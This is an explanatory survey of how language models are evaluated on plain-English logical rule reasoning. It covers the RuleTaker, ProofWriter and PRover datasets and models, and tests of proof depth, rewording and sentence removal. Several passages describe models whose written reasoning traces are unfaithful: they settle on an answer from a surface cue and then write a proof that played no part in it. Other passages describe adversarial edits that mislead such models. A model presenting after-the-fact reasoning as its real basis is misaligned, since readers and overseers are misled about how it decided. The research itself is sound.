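# Measuring faithfulness and zero-shot generalisation of language models on logical rule reasoning

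## What a rule-reasoning problem is and what is measured

In a rule-reasoning problem, a language model receives a short list of facts and if-then rules in plain English and must decide whether another statement follows from them. The problem contains all the information needed to answer. In 1959, John McCarthy described the Advice Taker, a program that would draw conclusions from stated knowledge. Most later systems needed this knowledge in a formal notation, which proved hard to write. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) left the facts and rules as English sentences and trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to answer true or false. Their problems are called RuleTaker.

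Researchers use such problems to measure how far a model's accuracy carries over from familiar problems to deeper, reworded or otherwise unseen ones, and whether the reasoning a model writes supports its answer. Computer-generated problems suit both purposes because a logic program can work out the right labels and list the proofs, and the generator controls how many steps a proof needs.

### Facts, rules, proof and depth

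Clark and colleagues illustrate the task with a theory about four people. The part that concerns Bob, slightly reworded and reordered, is this:

- Fact 1: Bob is big.
- Fact 2: Bob is round.
- Rule 1: Big people are rough.
- Rule 2: Rough people are green.
- Rule 3: Anyone round and big is blue.
- Rule 4: Anyone young and round is kind.

The query is "Bob is green".

A fact is a statement that the problem gives as true. A rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion, and the conclusion holds for anyone who meets all the conditions. A problem's facts and rules form its theory, and the query is the statement to judge. A proof is a chain of rule applications that leads from the facts to the query. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) draws a proof as a graph in which facts and rules alternate: Bob is big, Rule 1, Bob is rough, Rule 2, Bob is green.

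The depth of a statement is the number of successive rule applications in its shortest proof. "Bob is green" has depth 2, "Bob is rough" has depth 1, and "Bob is big" has depth 0 because the theory contains it as a fact. Depth can be smaller than the total number of rule applications in a proof. Suppose we added the rule "anyone who is rough and blue is quiet". Proving "Bob is quiet" would take three rule applications (Rule 1, Rule 3 and the new rule), but its depth would be 2 because Rules 1 and 3 don't depend on each other's conclusions. A statement can also have more than one proof, and some questions in the deepest ProofWriter dataset have more than 3,000.

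### Working forwards and backwards

Forward chaining starts from the given facts. It applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats until a round adds nothing new.

| Round | Known about Bob at the start | Rules that newly fire | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | big, round | 1 and 3 | rough, blue |
| 2 | big, round, rough, blue | 2 | green |
| 3 | big, round, rough, blue, green | none | nothing |

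"Green" is in the final set, so the answer is true. When each round applies all the available rules at once, a statement first appears in the round whose number equals its depth. Rule 4 never applies, because nothing establishes that Bob is young.

In section *5.3 Propositional Definite Clauses* of their 2023 textbook on artificial intelligence, Poole and Mackworth prove that, for rules without negation, forward chaining derives everything that follows from the theory and nothing else. The procedure also always halts.

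Backward chaining starts from the query and looks for a rule that concludes it. Rule 2 concludes "green", so the goal becomes "Bob is rough". Rule 1 concludes "rough", so the goal becomes "Bob is big". That is Fact 1, so no goals remain and the answer is again true. Backward chaining never derives "blue", which forward chaining derived even though the proof didn't need it. However, backward chaining can pick a rule that leads to no proof and have to try another. It can also loop. If the theory also had the rule that green people are rough, a search that didn't check for repeated goals could alternate between "green" and "rough" forever.

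Both procedures arrive at the same proof, and Poole and Mackworth note that a proof found in one direction can be converted to the other direction. A written solution may therefore present its steps in either order, and a fair check has to accept both.

### When no proof exists

The query "Bob is kind" matches the conclusion of Rule 4 only, which requires Bob to be young and round. He is round, but no fact establishes that he is young and no rule concludes that anyone is young, so the search fails. Nothing in the theory implies that he is not kind either, so the right label depends on a convention.

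Under the closed-world assumption, a statement counts as false if the theory cannot prove it. Under the open-world assumption, such a statement counts as false only if the theory proves its opposite, for example using a rule that big people are not kind. Otherwise it counts as unknown.

| Query | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is green | true | true |
| Bob is not green | false | false |
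| Bob is kind | false | unknown |
| Bob is not kind | true | unknown |

Clark and colleagues label "Bob is kind" false. Tafjord and colleagues built both closed-world and open-world versions of the data. Each convention suits some problems. The textbook's section *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption* describes a user who lists only the electrical switches that are up. If the list is complete, a program may conclude that every other switch is down. A two-sentence description of a stranger is hardly complete, so a sensible reader might answer "unknown" about Bob. A general-purpose model that gives this answer on a closed-world problem has not followed the convention, but its deduction may be sound. Unless the prompt stated the convention, the error count can't distinguish this mistake from faulty deduction.

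The conventions also affect how to interpret a score. Guessing scores 50% when true and false are equally common, but about 33% on the open-world data, where three labels are equally common. An accuracy of 60% is therefore weak with two labels and fair with three.

Negation as failure applies the closed-world assumption within rules, so a condition such as "not kind" holds whenever "kind" cannot be proved. Suppose we add Rule 5, that anyone big and not kind is quiet. Bob is big and cannot be proved kind, so he is quiet. If we then add the fact that Bob is young, Rule 4 implies that he is kind, and "Bob is quiet" can no longer be proved. Logicians call this property non-monotonicity, meaning that an extra fact can remove a conclusion, whereas with the first four rules alone it could only add conclusions. In an open world, Rule 5 would require a proof that Bob is not kind, and without one we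 would not know whether he is quiet.

Circular negation is a worse problem because two opposite sets of labels can fit the same theory equally well. This happens, for example, if people are kind when they are not quiet, and quiet when they are not kind. Clark and colleagues meant to discard such theories, but Tafjord and colleagues found that a bug had left a few in, and regenerated the theories that contained negation.

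When a query is unprovable, ProofWriter's target output is the word "None" instead of a proof, which leaves little to inspect. A model that writes "None" for "Bob is kind" may have tried Rule 4 and found that a condition was missing, or it may have guessed. Unprovable queries also need their own definition of depth. Clark and colleagues use the depth at which the attempted proof fails, while some of the ProofWriter results list these queries separately, so results grouped by depth do not always cover the same problems.

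### Four properties that can come apart

Models often write out their reasoning, called the trace or chain of thought, before or along with the answer. Four questions about the trace need to be answered separately.

The answer is correct if the final label is right, whatever the trace contains. A step is valid if its conclusion follows from the theory and the earlier steps. A trace is sufficient if its steps, assumed to be true, lead to the answer given. A trace is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on to reach that answer. The table below gives five possible traces for the query "Bob is green", whose correct label is true.

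| Trace | Answer correct | All steps valid | Sufficient | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is big, so he is rough. He is rough, so he is green. True. | yes | yes | yes | possibly |
| Bob is round. Round people are green, so he is green. True. | yes | no | yes | possibly |
| Bob is big, so he is rough. He is round and big, so he is blue. True. | yes | yes | no | incomplete at best |
| Bob is big, so he is rough. He is rough, so he is green. False. | no | yes | no | no |
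| True. Bob is big, so he is rough. He is rough, so he is green. (The model had settled on "true" before it began the proof.) | yes | yes | yes | no |

The second trace relies on a rule that does not exist, but it may still be faithful, because a trace can accurately record faulty reasoning. A model that misread "rough" as "round" in Rule 2 would have reached its answer in exactly this way.

The last trace contains the same proof as the first. Suppose that theories with many rules tended to be labelled "true" in the training data, and that the model learned this statistical feature, a surface property that predicts the label without any deduction. The model answers "true" because the theory has many rules, then writes a correct proof that played no part in the decision. Checking the proof against the theory would not reveal this. The order of the text is also weak evidence, since a model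 can settle on its answer first and still write the proof before the label. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on such "performative" traces, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often correct answers come with invalid reasoning on arithmetic word problems. The problems came from a generator that records which quantities each calculation needs. They trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, using only correct and minimal traces, and used a program to check every step of the output. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid traces nearly coincided. On longer problems accuracy fell, to 58.0% at 23 operations, and on the hardest problems 31.6% of the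 correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces had proper form and correct arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. The equivalent for Bob would be "he is blue, so he is green", a well-formed step with a true conclusion but no rule to justify it.

In a second experiment in the same work, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces copied from unrelated problems. These models never produced a valid trace, yet they answered 82% of in-distribution problems correctly. Most of this success came from short problems. At 15 operations, the models answered only about 20% correctly, not far above the 15% they would score by always answering zero. So a small network can get the answer to a short enough problem without writing a usable derivation. Puduppully and colleagues note that they measured validity, not faithfulness.

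Less exact checks give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) scored seven models on four benchmarks and found no significant correlation between answer accuracy and the coherence of the traces. This result rests on only 28 observations, and the coherence score detects only contradictions between neighbouring sentences, so it would miss the invented rule about round people, which contradicts nothing.

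### What "faithful" means

The general definition of faithfulness comes from interpretability research, which studies how to explain what a model does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The after-the-fact proof about Bob is highly plausible.

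Two of their guidelines apply to rule reasoning. The first is that people should not judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because a reader who already knew how the model worked would not need one. The second is that evaluators should not rely on human-provided gold labels, because these reflect expectations of what the model should have done. A gold proof, the correct proof that comes with a dataset, has the same drawback. Comparing a trace with it gives proof accuracy, which is useful but would count the after-the-fact proof as correct and the faithful trace that misreads Rule 2 as wrong.

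Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. They also argue that the claim that a system is transparent by design should be tested like any other.

One faithfulness test assumes that a model gives similar cases the same label only when it reasons about them in the same way. If replacing "Bob" with "Dan" leaves the label unchanged but produces a quite different explanation, the explanation is suspect. This assumption is doubtful for rule problems, which can have hundreds of proofs. A model could use one proof for Bob and another for Dan and report both truthfully.

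Their paper also mentions a measure called sufficiency, but it differs from the one in the table. It measures how well a model's prediction holds up when the model receives only the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important. Sufficiency in the table is a matter of logic, and a reader can judge it for a trace about Bob without access to the model.

A more recent paper, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), requires a faithful trace to give a correct, though possibly simplified, causal account of the computation behind the answer. It names four conditions, which apply to the Bob problem as follows.

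- **Causal relevance.** The written steps matter to the answer. If "Bob is rough" becomes "Bob is not rough" in the trace and the model still answers "true", that step was idle.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer comes from the written reasoning. It does not if a stray hint in the prompt decided the label and the proof came afterwards.
- **Completeness.** The trace discloses every critical cause. A model that used the number of rules as a cue would have to mention it, though it need not report every internal calculation.
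- **Soundness.** The steps meet the standards of correct reasoning.

Barez and colleagues write that the fourth condition, soundness, is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but shortly afterwards they call the conditions jointly necessary. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, avoid this conflict by separating faithfulness from validity. They call a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, and valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. This division fits rule problems better because a program can check validity from the text alone, while evidence of faithfulness has to come from the model's behaviour or internals, most often from experiments that alter the trace or the prompt and check whether the answer changes.

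Sometimes the text alone can raise doubts about whether a reasoning trace is faithful. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 when the correct value is 13, then uses 13 a few lines later without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would have led to the wrong answer, so some computation outside the trace must have supplied the correct one.

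### Familiar problems, new problems and the two senses of "zero-shot"

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new problems produced in the same way as the training problems. For example, a model trained on generated theories with proofs up to depth 3 would be tested on new theories from the same generator, with the same depth limit. Zero-shot transfer is performance on a kind of problem that was not in the model's training data, such as proofs of depth 5 for that same model. Clark and colleagues use "zero shot" in this sense when they test their trained models on hand-written rules.

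Zero-shot prompting, by contrast, means asking a general model to solve a problem with an instruction but no worked examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, popularised this usage and warns in a footnote that the phrase "zero-shot transfer" is potentially ambiguous. The term "zero-shot prompting" describes only what is in the prompt, so it would still apply if a model had trained on thousands of RuleTaker problems and then received the Bob problem with a bare instruction, even though that model would not be showing zero-shot transfer.

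Telling in-distribution accuracy from transfer therefore requires knowledge of the training data. Puduppully and colleagues had this knowledge because they trained their models from scratch and set the limit of 15 operations themselves. For large general models, the distinction is less clear. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) therefore uses a toy model, a network trained on simple stories free of typing errors, so that errors introduced later were certain to be new to it. The distinction is even harder to draw for closed models, because outsiders cannot inspect their training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, compares a closed model's loss of accuracy with the losses that open models show on unfamiliar data. This evidence is indirect, because a drop in accuracy can mean either that the problems are new to the model or that they are harder, and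 in rule reasoning deeper problems are both.

Public datasets add to the uncertainty. The RuleTaker problems have been free to download since 2020, so any model trained on a large crawl of the web may have been trained on them. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two forms of this contamination. If the training data included the test problems themselves, the model may have memorised the answers. If it included only other examples of the same task, the test is still not truly zero-shot, because practice on similar problems makes new ones easier. Changing the names and generating new rules guards against memorised answers but doesn't remove the advantage of this practice.

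## Classifiers tested on deeper proofs, new wording and hand-written rules

Clark and colleagues generated all the rule-reasoning training data themselves, so they could separate familiar problems from unfamiliar ones. They trained classifiers, which output only a label, on RuleTaker problems up to a chosen depth. They then tested the classifiers, without further training, on deeper problems, two sets of hand-written rules, and rules that crowdworkers had reworded. They also deleted sentences one at a time to see which ones an answer depended on.

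### How the problems are generated

The generator starts by picking a small vocabulary, which makes the conclusion of one rule more likely to match a condition of another. Half of the theories use people and attributes, as in the Bob example, and half use animals, attributes and relations such as "chases" or "likes". Half of the theories of each kind contain negation.

The generator then produces up to 16 facts and up to nine rules, each rule with one or two conditions. Most rules are about "someone" or "something", and roughly a fifth start with a named individual. The subject of a rule's conclusion must appear in its conditions, a restriction that matters for the hand-written rules below.

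Next, a program works out every conclusion by forward chaining, with negation as failure, and records every proof. If the theory contradicts itself, or has no statement as deep as the dataset requires, the program discards it and the generator starts again.

The questions are provable statements, unprovable statements and the negations of both, labelled under the closed-world assumption. A theory with maximum depth *d* yields up to 4(*d* + 1) questions, or 16 for a maximum depth of 3. The word "not" appears in both true and false questions, so it doesn't reveal the label. *Multi-Step Deductive Reasoning Over Natural Language* (2022) introduced a later dataset, PARARULE-Plus, to correct a shortage of deep problems, with about 100,000 examples at each depth from 2 to 5. *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* (2025) reports that all true queries in PARARULE-Plus had the form "A is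 B" and all false ones "A is not B". A model could therefore score 100% by looking for "not" and ignoring the theory.

In the last step, templates turn the logic into English sentences such as "If someone is young and round then they are kind" or "All rough people are green".

Clark and colleagues ran this procedure five times, with maximum proof depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, to make five datasets of 100,000 questions each. They changed only the depth setting, but this also affects the theories, because a theory with a depth-3 proof needs at least three rules. No theory appears in both the training and the test data.

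The main model was RoBERTa-large, a transformer pre-trained on ordinary text. Clark and colleagues first fine-tuned it on reading-comprehension questions from school exams, then trained a separate copy on each dataset. The model reads the theory and the query together and outputs a single number, without writing a reasoning trace. A positive number means true, and anything else means false.

### Deeper proofs

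All five models scored at least 99% on new problems from their own datasets. The next table gives their accuracy, in percent, on the test questions of the deepest dataset. Each column is one model, labelled with the greatest depth in its training data.

| Depth of question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
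| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |
| All questions | 53.5 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 99.2 |

The models trained to depth 2 and depth 3 scored 99.5% and 99.3% on their own test data, but 37.2% and 97.6% on questions at depth 5. In-distribution accuracy did not predict this difference. The average over all questions also understates it, because more than two thirds of the questions have a depth of 2 or less, which brings the depth-2 model's average up to 83.9%.

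Each model remained nearly perfect up to the depth it was trained on, even though every question in the table comes from a theory that supports a depth-5 proof. Longer theories therefore do not explain the failures.

Many of the scores are far below the 50% that guessing would give. The model trained at depth 0 had seen only questions it could answer by checking whether the theory contained the statement, and it learned to treat everything else as false. This habit gives "false" for "Bob is green" and presumably "true" for "Bob is not green", and both answers are wrong. Clark and colleagues explain that most questions beyond depth 2 are about provable facts, so the habit fails on nearly all of them. The depth-2 model probably scored 37.2% for a similar reason, answering as if no proof existed when a chain was too long for it to follow.

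This explanation also points to a weakness in the data, because depth could help a model predict the label if most deep questions concern provable facts. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) removes this cue by balancing the unprovable questions by how many rounds forward chaining takes to run out of new conclusions. Its models train on depths up to 6 and are tested on depths up to 12, whereas RuleTaker's tests stop at 5.

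It is unclear why one extra level of training made so much difference. The jump was smaller for BERT, an older transformer, whose accuracy on the deepest dataset was 90.6% after training to depth 2 and 95.3% after depth 3. Depth 3 is therefore not a general threshold. The mix of depths may matter too, since every RuleTaker training set includes shallow questions. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) compared training mixtures with and without shallow problems, defined as those needing one to three steps. For two of its three models, every mixture with shallow problems beat every mixture without them. For the third, the results without shallow problems varied widely between training runs.

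The type of problem also affects transfer to longer proofs. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on propositional statements with proofs up to a fixed length and tested them on longer ones. Models that wrote reasoning traces did well on tasks with many different statements and short proofs, but did worse than models that wrote no traces on tasks with few statements and long proofs.

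In RuleTaker's depth tests, the training and test problems came from the same generator, so a model could succeed with a method that works only on the easy problems this generator tends to produce. To check how easy these problems are, Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, gave them to a theorem prover and counted how often it had to try out a truth value and how often it had to backtrack. The median was zero for both. They then wrote harder problems in RuleTaker's rule language, using logical puzzles that were about as likely to be consistent as contradictory, which tend to require more search. A RoBERTa model trained on RuleTaker scored 98.7% on the standard test but 59.6% on the harder problems, where guessing would score 50%.

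The harder problems were also of a kind the model had not trained on, so this drop doesn't prove that RoBERTa could not have learned them. RoBERTa averaged 89.5% on a related set of hard problems about ingredients after training on such problems. RuleTaker training had apparently taught the model to follow chains of rules but not to search among alternatives.

### Hand-written rules

Clark and colleagues tested zero-shot transfer on two sets of rules that were written independently of their generated data and used almost entirely new vocabulary.

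The first set, Birds, is a well-known logic puzzle. Under its rules, a bird can fly if it is not abnormal, and ostriches and wounded birds are abnormal. Arthur is a bird, and nothing proves him abnormal, so "Arthur can fly" is true. The two versions differ only in whether birds "can fly" or "are flying". The second set, Electricity, describes when a light bulb, bell or radio works. Its four versions have 5, 6, 11 and 12 rules, and each is paired with randomly chosen facts, such as whether the switch is on. Accuracy is again in percent, with columns labelled by training depth.

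| Rules | Questions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds 1 | 40 | 80.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Birds 2 | 40 | 80.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Electricity 1 | 162 | 77.8 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 | 96.9 |
| Electricity 2 | 180 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 97.2 | 100 | 98.3 |
| Electricity 3 | 624 | 80.8 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 91.8 |
| Electricity 4 | 4,224 | 91.9 | 97.5 | 93.6 | 86.0 | 76.7 |

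Most of these scores are high, but so are those of the lookup model, which cannot apply a rule. It got 80% on Birds, so a perfect score there means eight more correct answers out of 40. The results show that the trained models can handle new words and negation as failure, but only on a very small test.

Training on deeper problems reduced accuracy on Electricity 4. The model trained to depth 1 scored 97.5%, while the model trained to depth 5 scored 76.7%, below the lookup model's 91.9%. Clark and colleagues found that nearly all the errors made by the more deeply trained models occurred when the query matched the conclusion of a rule whose conditions were not all met. The models answered "true" when the correct answer was "false".

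The errors were most common when the subject of the query was not the subject of any of the rule's conditions. An example is the rule "if a current runs through a light bulb, then the light bulb is glowing", where the current is the subject of the condition and the light bulb is the subject of the conclusion. Rules like this were very rare in the training data. Electricity 4 also has a rule with three conditions, while the generator never used more than two. Clark and colleagues don't say whether this contributed to the errors.

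The lookup model avoided these errors because it labels every unstated conclusion false. Its score of 91.9% suggests that few Electricity 4 questions require a successful chain of rules, so models lose points mostly by applying rules too readily. Training on deeper proofs gave the models more practice at finding chains, but it didn't ensure that they checked every condition in an unfamiliar kind of rule.

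### Reworded rules

To test more natural English, Clark and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rewrite the facts and rules in their own words. The facts that Alan is blue, rough and young might become "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue." A program rejected any rewrite that omitted a key attribute or added another. Clark and colleagues assembled the accepted rewrites into ParaRules, a dataset of 40,000 questions about some 2,000 theories, all without negation. They used different rewrites for training and testing.

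The table compares the model trained to depth 5 on template English with a model trained on both the depth-3 dataset and the ParaRules training problems.

| Depth of question | Accuracy without paraphrases in training (%) | Accuracy with paraphrases in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.8 | 99.8 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 48.6 | 98.2 |
| 3 | 26.6 | 96.7 |
| 4 | 25.4 | 90.1 |
| All questions | 66.6 | 98.8 |

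The first model scored 99.2% on depth-4 questions in template English but 25.4% when the wording changed. Even on lookups, its accuracy fell to 85.8%. A proof of depth 4 uses at least one fact and four rules, and misreading any one of them can make the proof fail. The model then tends to answer as if the statement were unprovable, which again puts accuracy below chance.

The second model's 98.8% shows that RoBERTa can learn this style of writing, but it does not measure zero-shot transfer. Although the rewrites in the test were new to the model, it had trained on the same kind of problem.

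Some of the improvement may also come from learning conventions that strict deduction would not allow. In one ParaRules theory, Charlie "has green teeth", and the dataset labels him as green. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this does not strictly follow, but they consider tolerance of loose wording desirable. A model that did not conclude that Charlie is green would be marked wrong, even though its answer would be defensible.

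A further experiment suggests that the models used knowledge of English from pre-training. Clark and colleagues systematically replaced every word in the depth-3 dataset with a random word, which removed the grammar but kept the logical structure. After training on this version, RoBERTa scored 83.3% on new problems of the same kind, compared with 99.3% on the original. A model can therefore learn much of the task from patterns of repeated symbols, but ordinary language makes it easier.

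### Removing one sentence at a time

A correct label doesn't show which parts of the theory the model used, so Clark and colleagues removed single sentences from theories and checked whether the answer changed.

Clark and colleagues called a sentence critical if every proof of the statement uses it. For "Bob is green", the critical sentences are "Bob is big", "Big people are rough" and "Rough people are green". Removing any one of them makes the statement unprovable, so the answer should change from true to false. Removing "Bob is round" or the rule about kindness should not change the answer. They left out theories with negation because removing a sentence from one can make a new conclusion provable.

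The test covered 5,904 provable statements and 113,978 removals, of which 20,746 took away a critical sentence and 93,232 an irrelevant one. When the model's original answer was right, removing a critical sentence changed that answer to false 81% of the time (16,654 of 20,549 cases). Removing an irrelevant sentence left the answer at true more than 99% of the time.

Overall accuracy after a removal was 96.3%, but a model that always answered "true" would have scored about 82%, because most of the removed sentences were irrelevant. The 81% accuracy on cases where the statement no longer followed is more informative. In the other 19% of these cases, the model still asserted the statement.

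The same data can show which sentences mattered to each answer. When removing a sentence changed the answer, that sentence was almost always part of the proof (98.7% precision). The method found 86.9% of the critical sentences, and for over 70% of the statements it identified exactly the right set. One failure was the statement "The squirrel is green", whose proof requires five sentences. Only two of them flipped the answer when removed individually, and removing an irrelevant rule also flipped it. A model that relied only on the full proof would have changed its answer when any of the five sentences was removed, and removing the irrelevant rule would have had no effect.

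Later researchers looked for edits that expose such failures more often. Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, trained a second network to choose edits that would mislead a RuleTaker model. It could delete sentences, negate the query or replace a fact with a rule that leads to the same fact. A logic program worked out the correct label for each edited problem. Two standard attack methods appeared to succeed more than 80% of the time, but their success rates fell to 21.5% and 10.1% after relabelling. In most of the apparent successes, the edit had changed the correct answer and the model had given the new one.

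The RuleTaker model had an accuracy of 99.3% on ordinary problems. The chosen edits fooled it 28.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% for random edits. The rate for chosen edits rose with proof length, from 19.3% at length 1 to 47.4% at length 3 or more. In one common failure, an edit deleted a starting fact from a deep proof, which made the statement unprovable, but the model still answered "true". Gaskell and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the query and stops before it reaches the facts. After the model was trained on the edited problems, its accuracy on them rose from 71.4% to 96.9%, so the weakness came at least partly from a gap in the training data.

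Adding a condition to a rule can make a conclusion unknown, just as removing a fact can. If Charlie is tall, and Erin is kind whenever Charlie is tall, then Erin is kind. If the rule also requires Charlie to be round, we no longer know whether Erin is kind. *RobustLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) tested small edits like this one, along with edits using "or" and "not". On a measure that combines precision and recall, RoBERTa-large scored 1.00 on problems like those in its training data but 0.47 on the edited sets. Three computer science graduate students scored 0.88 on a sample. When Sanyal and colleagues removed the "unknown" label from both training and testing, RoBERTa's score rose to 0.83. Much of its difficulty therefore lay in recognising when the facts and rules neither prove nor disprove a statement.

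Results like these also depend on how varied the training problems are. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) built all their problems from a single template. BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama got every theory right when the rules were intact or when a redundant rule was missing, but only 25% to 29.5% right when an essential rule was missing. One wrong answer makes the whole theory count as wrong. Bao and colleagues argue that variation within the template prevents trivial memorisation, but the models often kept their old answers after the supporting rule was removed. RuleTaker's theories differ much more from one another, which may be why its model changed its answers after most of the critical removals.

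The original removal test shows that the classifier's answers depend on specific sentences in the theory. Removing irrelevant sentences serves as a control, showing that shortening the text does not by itself make the model answer "false". A few informal examples also suggest that the theory can override general knowledge. When Clark and colleagues told the model that metals conduct electricity, plastic is a metal and nails are plastic, it answered that a nail conducts electricity.

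The removal test doesn't show how the model combines the sentences. Forward and backward chaining would both change their answer when a critical sentence is removed, and a cruder method could too. Suppose a model traced matching words from "green" to "rough" to "big" and checked only the first condition of each rule. It would pass every removal test for "Bob is green", because each rule in that proof has one condition. For "Bob is blue", which requires him to be both big and round, it could miss the removal of one of those facts. This method would produce the kind of error seen in Electricity 4 and in the edited rules, but none of these experiments shows that the models use it.

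Clark and colleagues leave open whether their model is really reasoning. They describe the list of critical sentences, which the experimenters construct from the model's behaviour, as a first step towards an explanation. The list identifies some of the sentences that affected the answer, but not their order or the intermediate conclusions. A model such as ProofWriter writes out a proof, so readers can inspect those steps.

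## Models that must give a proof as well as an answer

Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) argue in *PROVER* that a reasoning model should give a proof with each answer if people are to rely on it. They trained PRover, the first model to do this on RuleTaker problems. ProofWriter followed later the same year.

Both systems answer familiar questions almost perfectly, but their proofs are less accurate. The size of this gap depends partly on what counts as a correct proof.

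### Scoring by exact match

PRover represents a proof as a graph of sentences from the theory. For "Bob is green", the graph is Fact 1 → Rule 1 → Rule 2. An arrow from a fact to a rule means the fact meets one of the rule's conditions, and an arrow between two rules means the first rule's conclusion meets a condition of the second. The intermediate conclusion "Bob is rough" does not appear in the graph. A special node stands for any condition that holds by negation as failure. For an unprovable query, the gold proof is the shallowest branch of the search that fails. For "Bob is kind", this would be Rule 4 with nothing to support it.

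A proof scores 1 if its nodes and arrows exactly match those of any gold proof for the question, and 0 otherwise. *multiPRover* (Saha, Yadav and Bansal, 2021) reports that about 13% of the questions in the deepest dataset have more than one correct proof, rising to 23.1% at depth 5.

The score is therefore strict mainly because it gives no partial credit for proofs with small errors. If a model gives the right proof of "Bob is green" but adds an arrow from Fact 2, "Bob is round", to Rule 1, it scores 0, the same as a proof made of random sentences. PRover often made small errors. Among its depth-5 proofs with the wrong arrows, 35% contained every gold arrow plus some extra ones, and another 21% contained only gold arrows but not all of them.

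The score is lenient about intermediate conclusions. PRover's graphs leave them out, so Tafjord and colleagues ignored them when comparing the two systems. A proof that cited Fact 1 and Rule 1 correctly but wrongly concluded "Bob is tall" from them could still pass. Some later benchmarks, such as the one in *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), use a logic solver to check each step instead of a gold proof.

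### PRover: choosing the pieces, then assembling them

PRover keeps the answer classifier from the RoBERTa model that Clark and colleagues used and adds two more. One predicts whether each fact or rule belongs in the proof. The other estimates, for each ordered pair of sentences, the probability *p* that an arrow runs from the first to the second in the proof.

An optimisation program then assembles the graph. It keeps the sentences that the second classifier chose and searches for the highest-scoring set of arrows between them. If an arrow has probability *p*, including it adds *p* to the score and omitting it adds 1 − *p*. Without other restrictions, the program would keep every arrow with a probability above 0.5, but it must also exclude invalid arrows, such as those between two facts, and produce a connected graph. It may therefore include an arrow with a probability of 0.4 if the graph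 would otherwise be disconnected. When Saha and colleagues removed these restrictions from both training and assembly, proof accuracy fell from 87.1% to 81.9%.

This design doesn't make the answer depend on the proof. The three classifiers share RoBERTa's encoding of the text, but the answer classifier doesn't receive the proof graph. As evidence that answers and proofs agree, Saha and colleagues point out that when the proof is right, the answer is almost always right. This is weak evidence, because 99.3% of all answers were right, so the same pattern would appear even if answers and proofs were unrelated.

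Less successful models give a better test of whether a correct proof comes with a correct answer. *Interpretable Proof Generation via Iterative Backward Reasoning* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2022) reports results for PRobr, a successor to PRover, trained only on depth-0 questions. PRobr gave a correct proof for 50.7% of the test questions, but both a correct proof and a correct answer for only 41.3%, so it gave a correct proof with a wrong answer on more than 9% of the questions.

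### ProofWriter: all at once or one step at a time

ProofWriter uses T5, a transformer that generates text, so it can write a proof instead of classifying the proof's parts. Tafjord and colleagues trained it in two ways.

The all-at-once model reads the theory and the query, then writes the answer followed by the whole proof. For "Bob is green", the proof would look like this:

`# rule2%conc1 # rule1%conc2 fact1; with conc1: Bob is green. conc2: Bob is rough.`

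Each # marks a rule application, and each % attaches a conclusion to its rule. The string runs from the query back to the facts. Here, conclusion 1 follows by Rule 2 from conclusion 2, which follows by Rule 1 from Fact 1. The model has to write the entire proof structure before it puts any intermediate conclusion into words.

The iterative model never sees the query. It reads the theory and writes one conclusion that follows by a single rule application, together with the sentences that support it. The procedure for Bob could run as follows:

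1. The model writes "Bob is rough", citing Fact 1 and Rule 1.
2. An ordinary program adds "Bob is rough" to the theory and asks for another conclusion.
3. The model writes "Bob is green", citing the new sentence and Rule 2.
4. The program continues until the model writes "None", by which time it should also have derived "Bob is blue".
5. The program looks for the query, or its negation, among the conclusions and joins the cited steps into a proof.

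This is forward chaining, with a neural network applying the rules. If the network derives neither the query nor its negation, the program gives the label that the closed-world or open-world convention assigns to unprovable statements.

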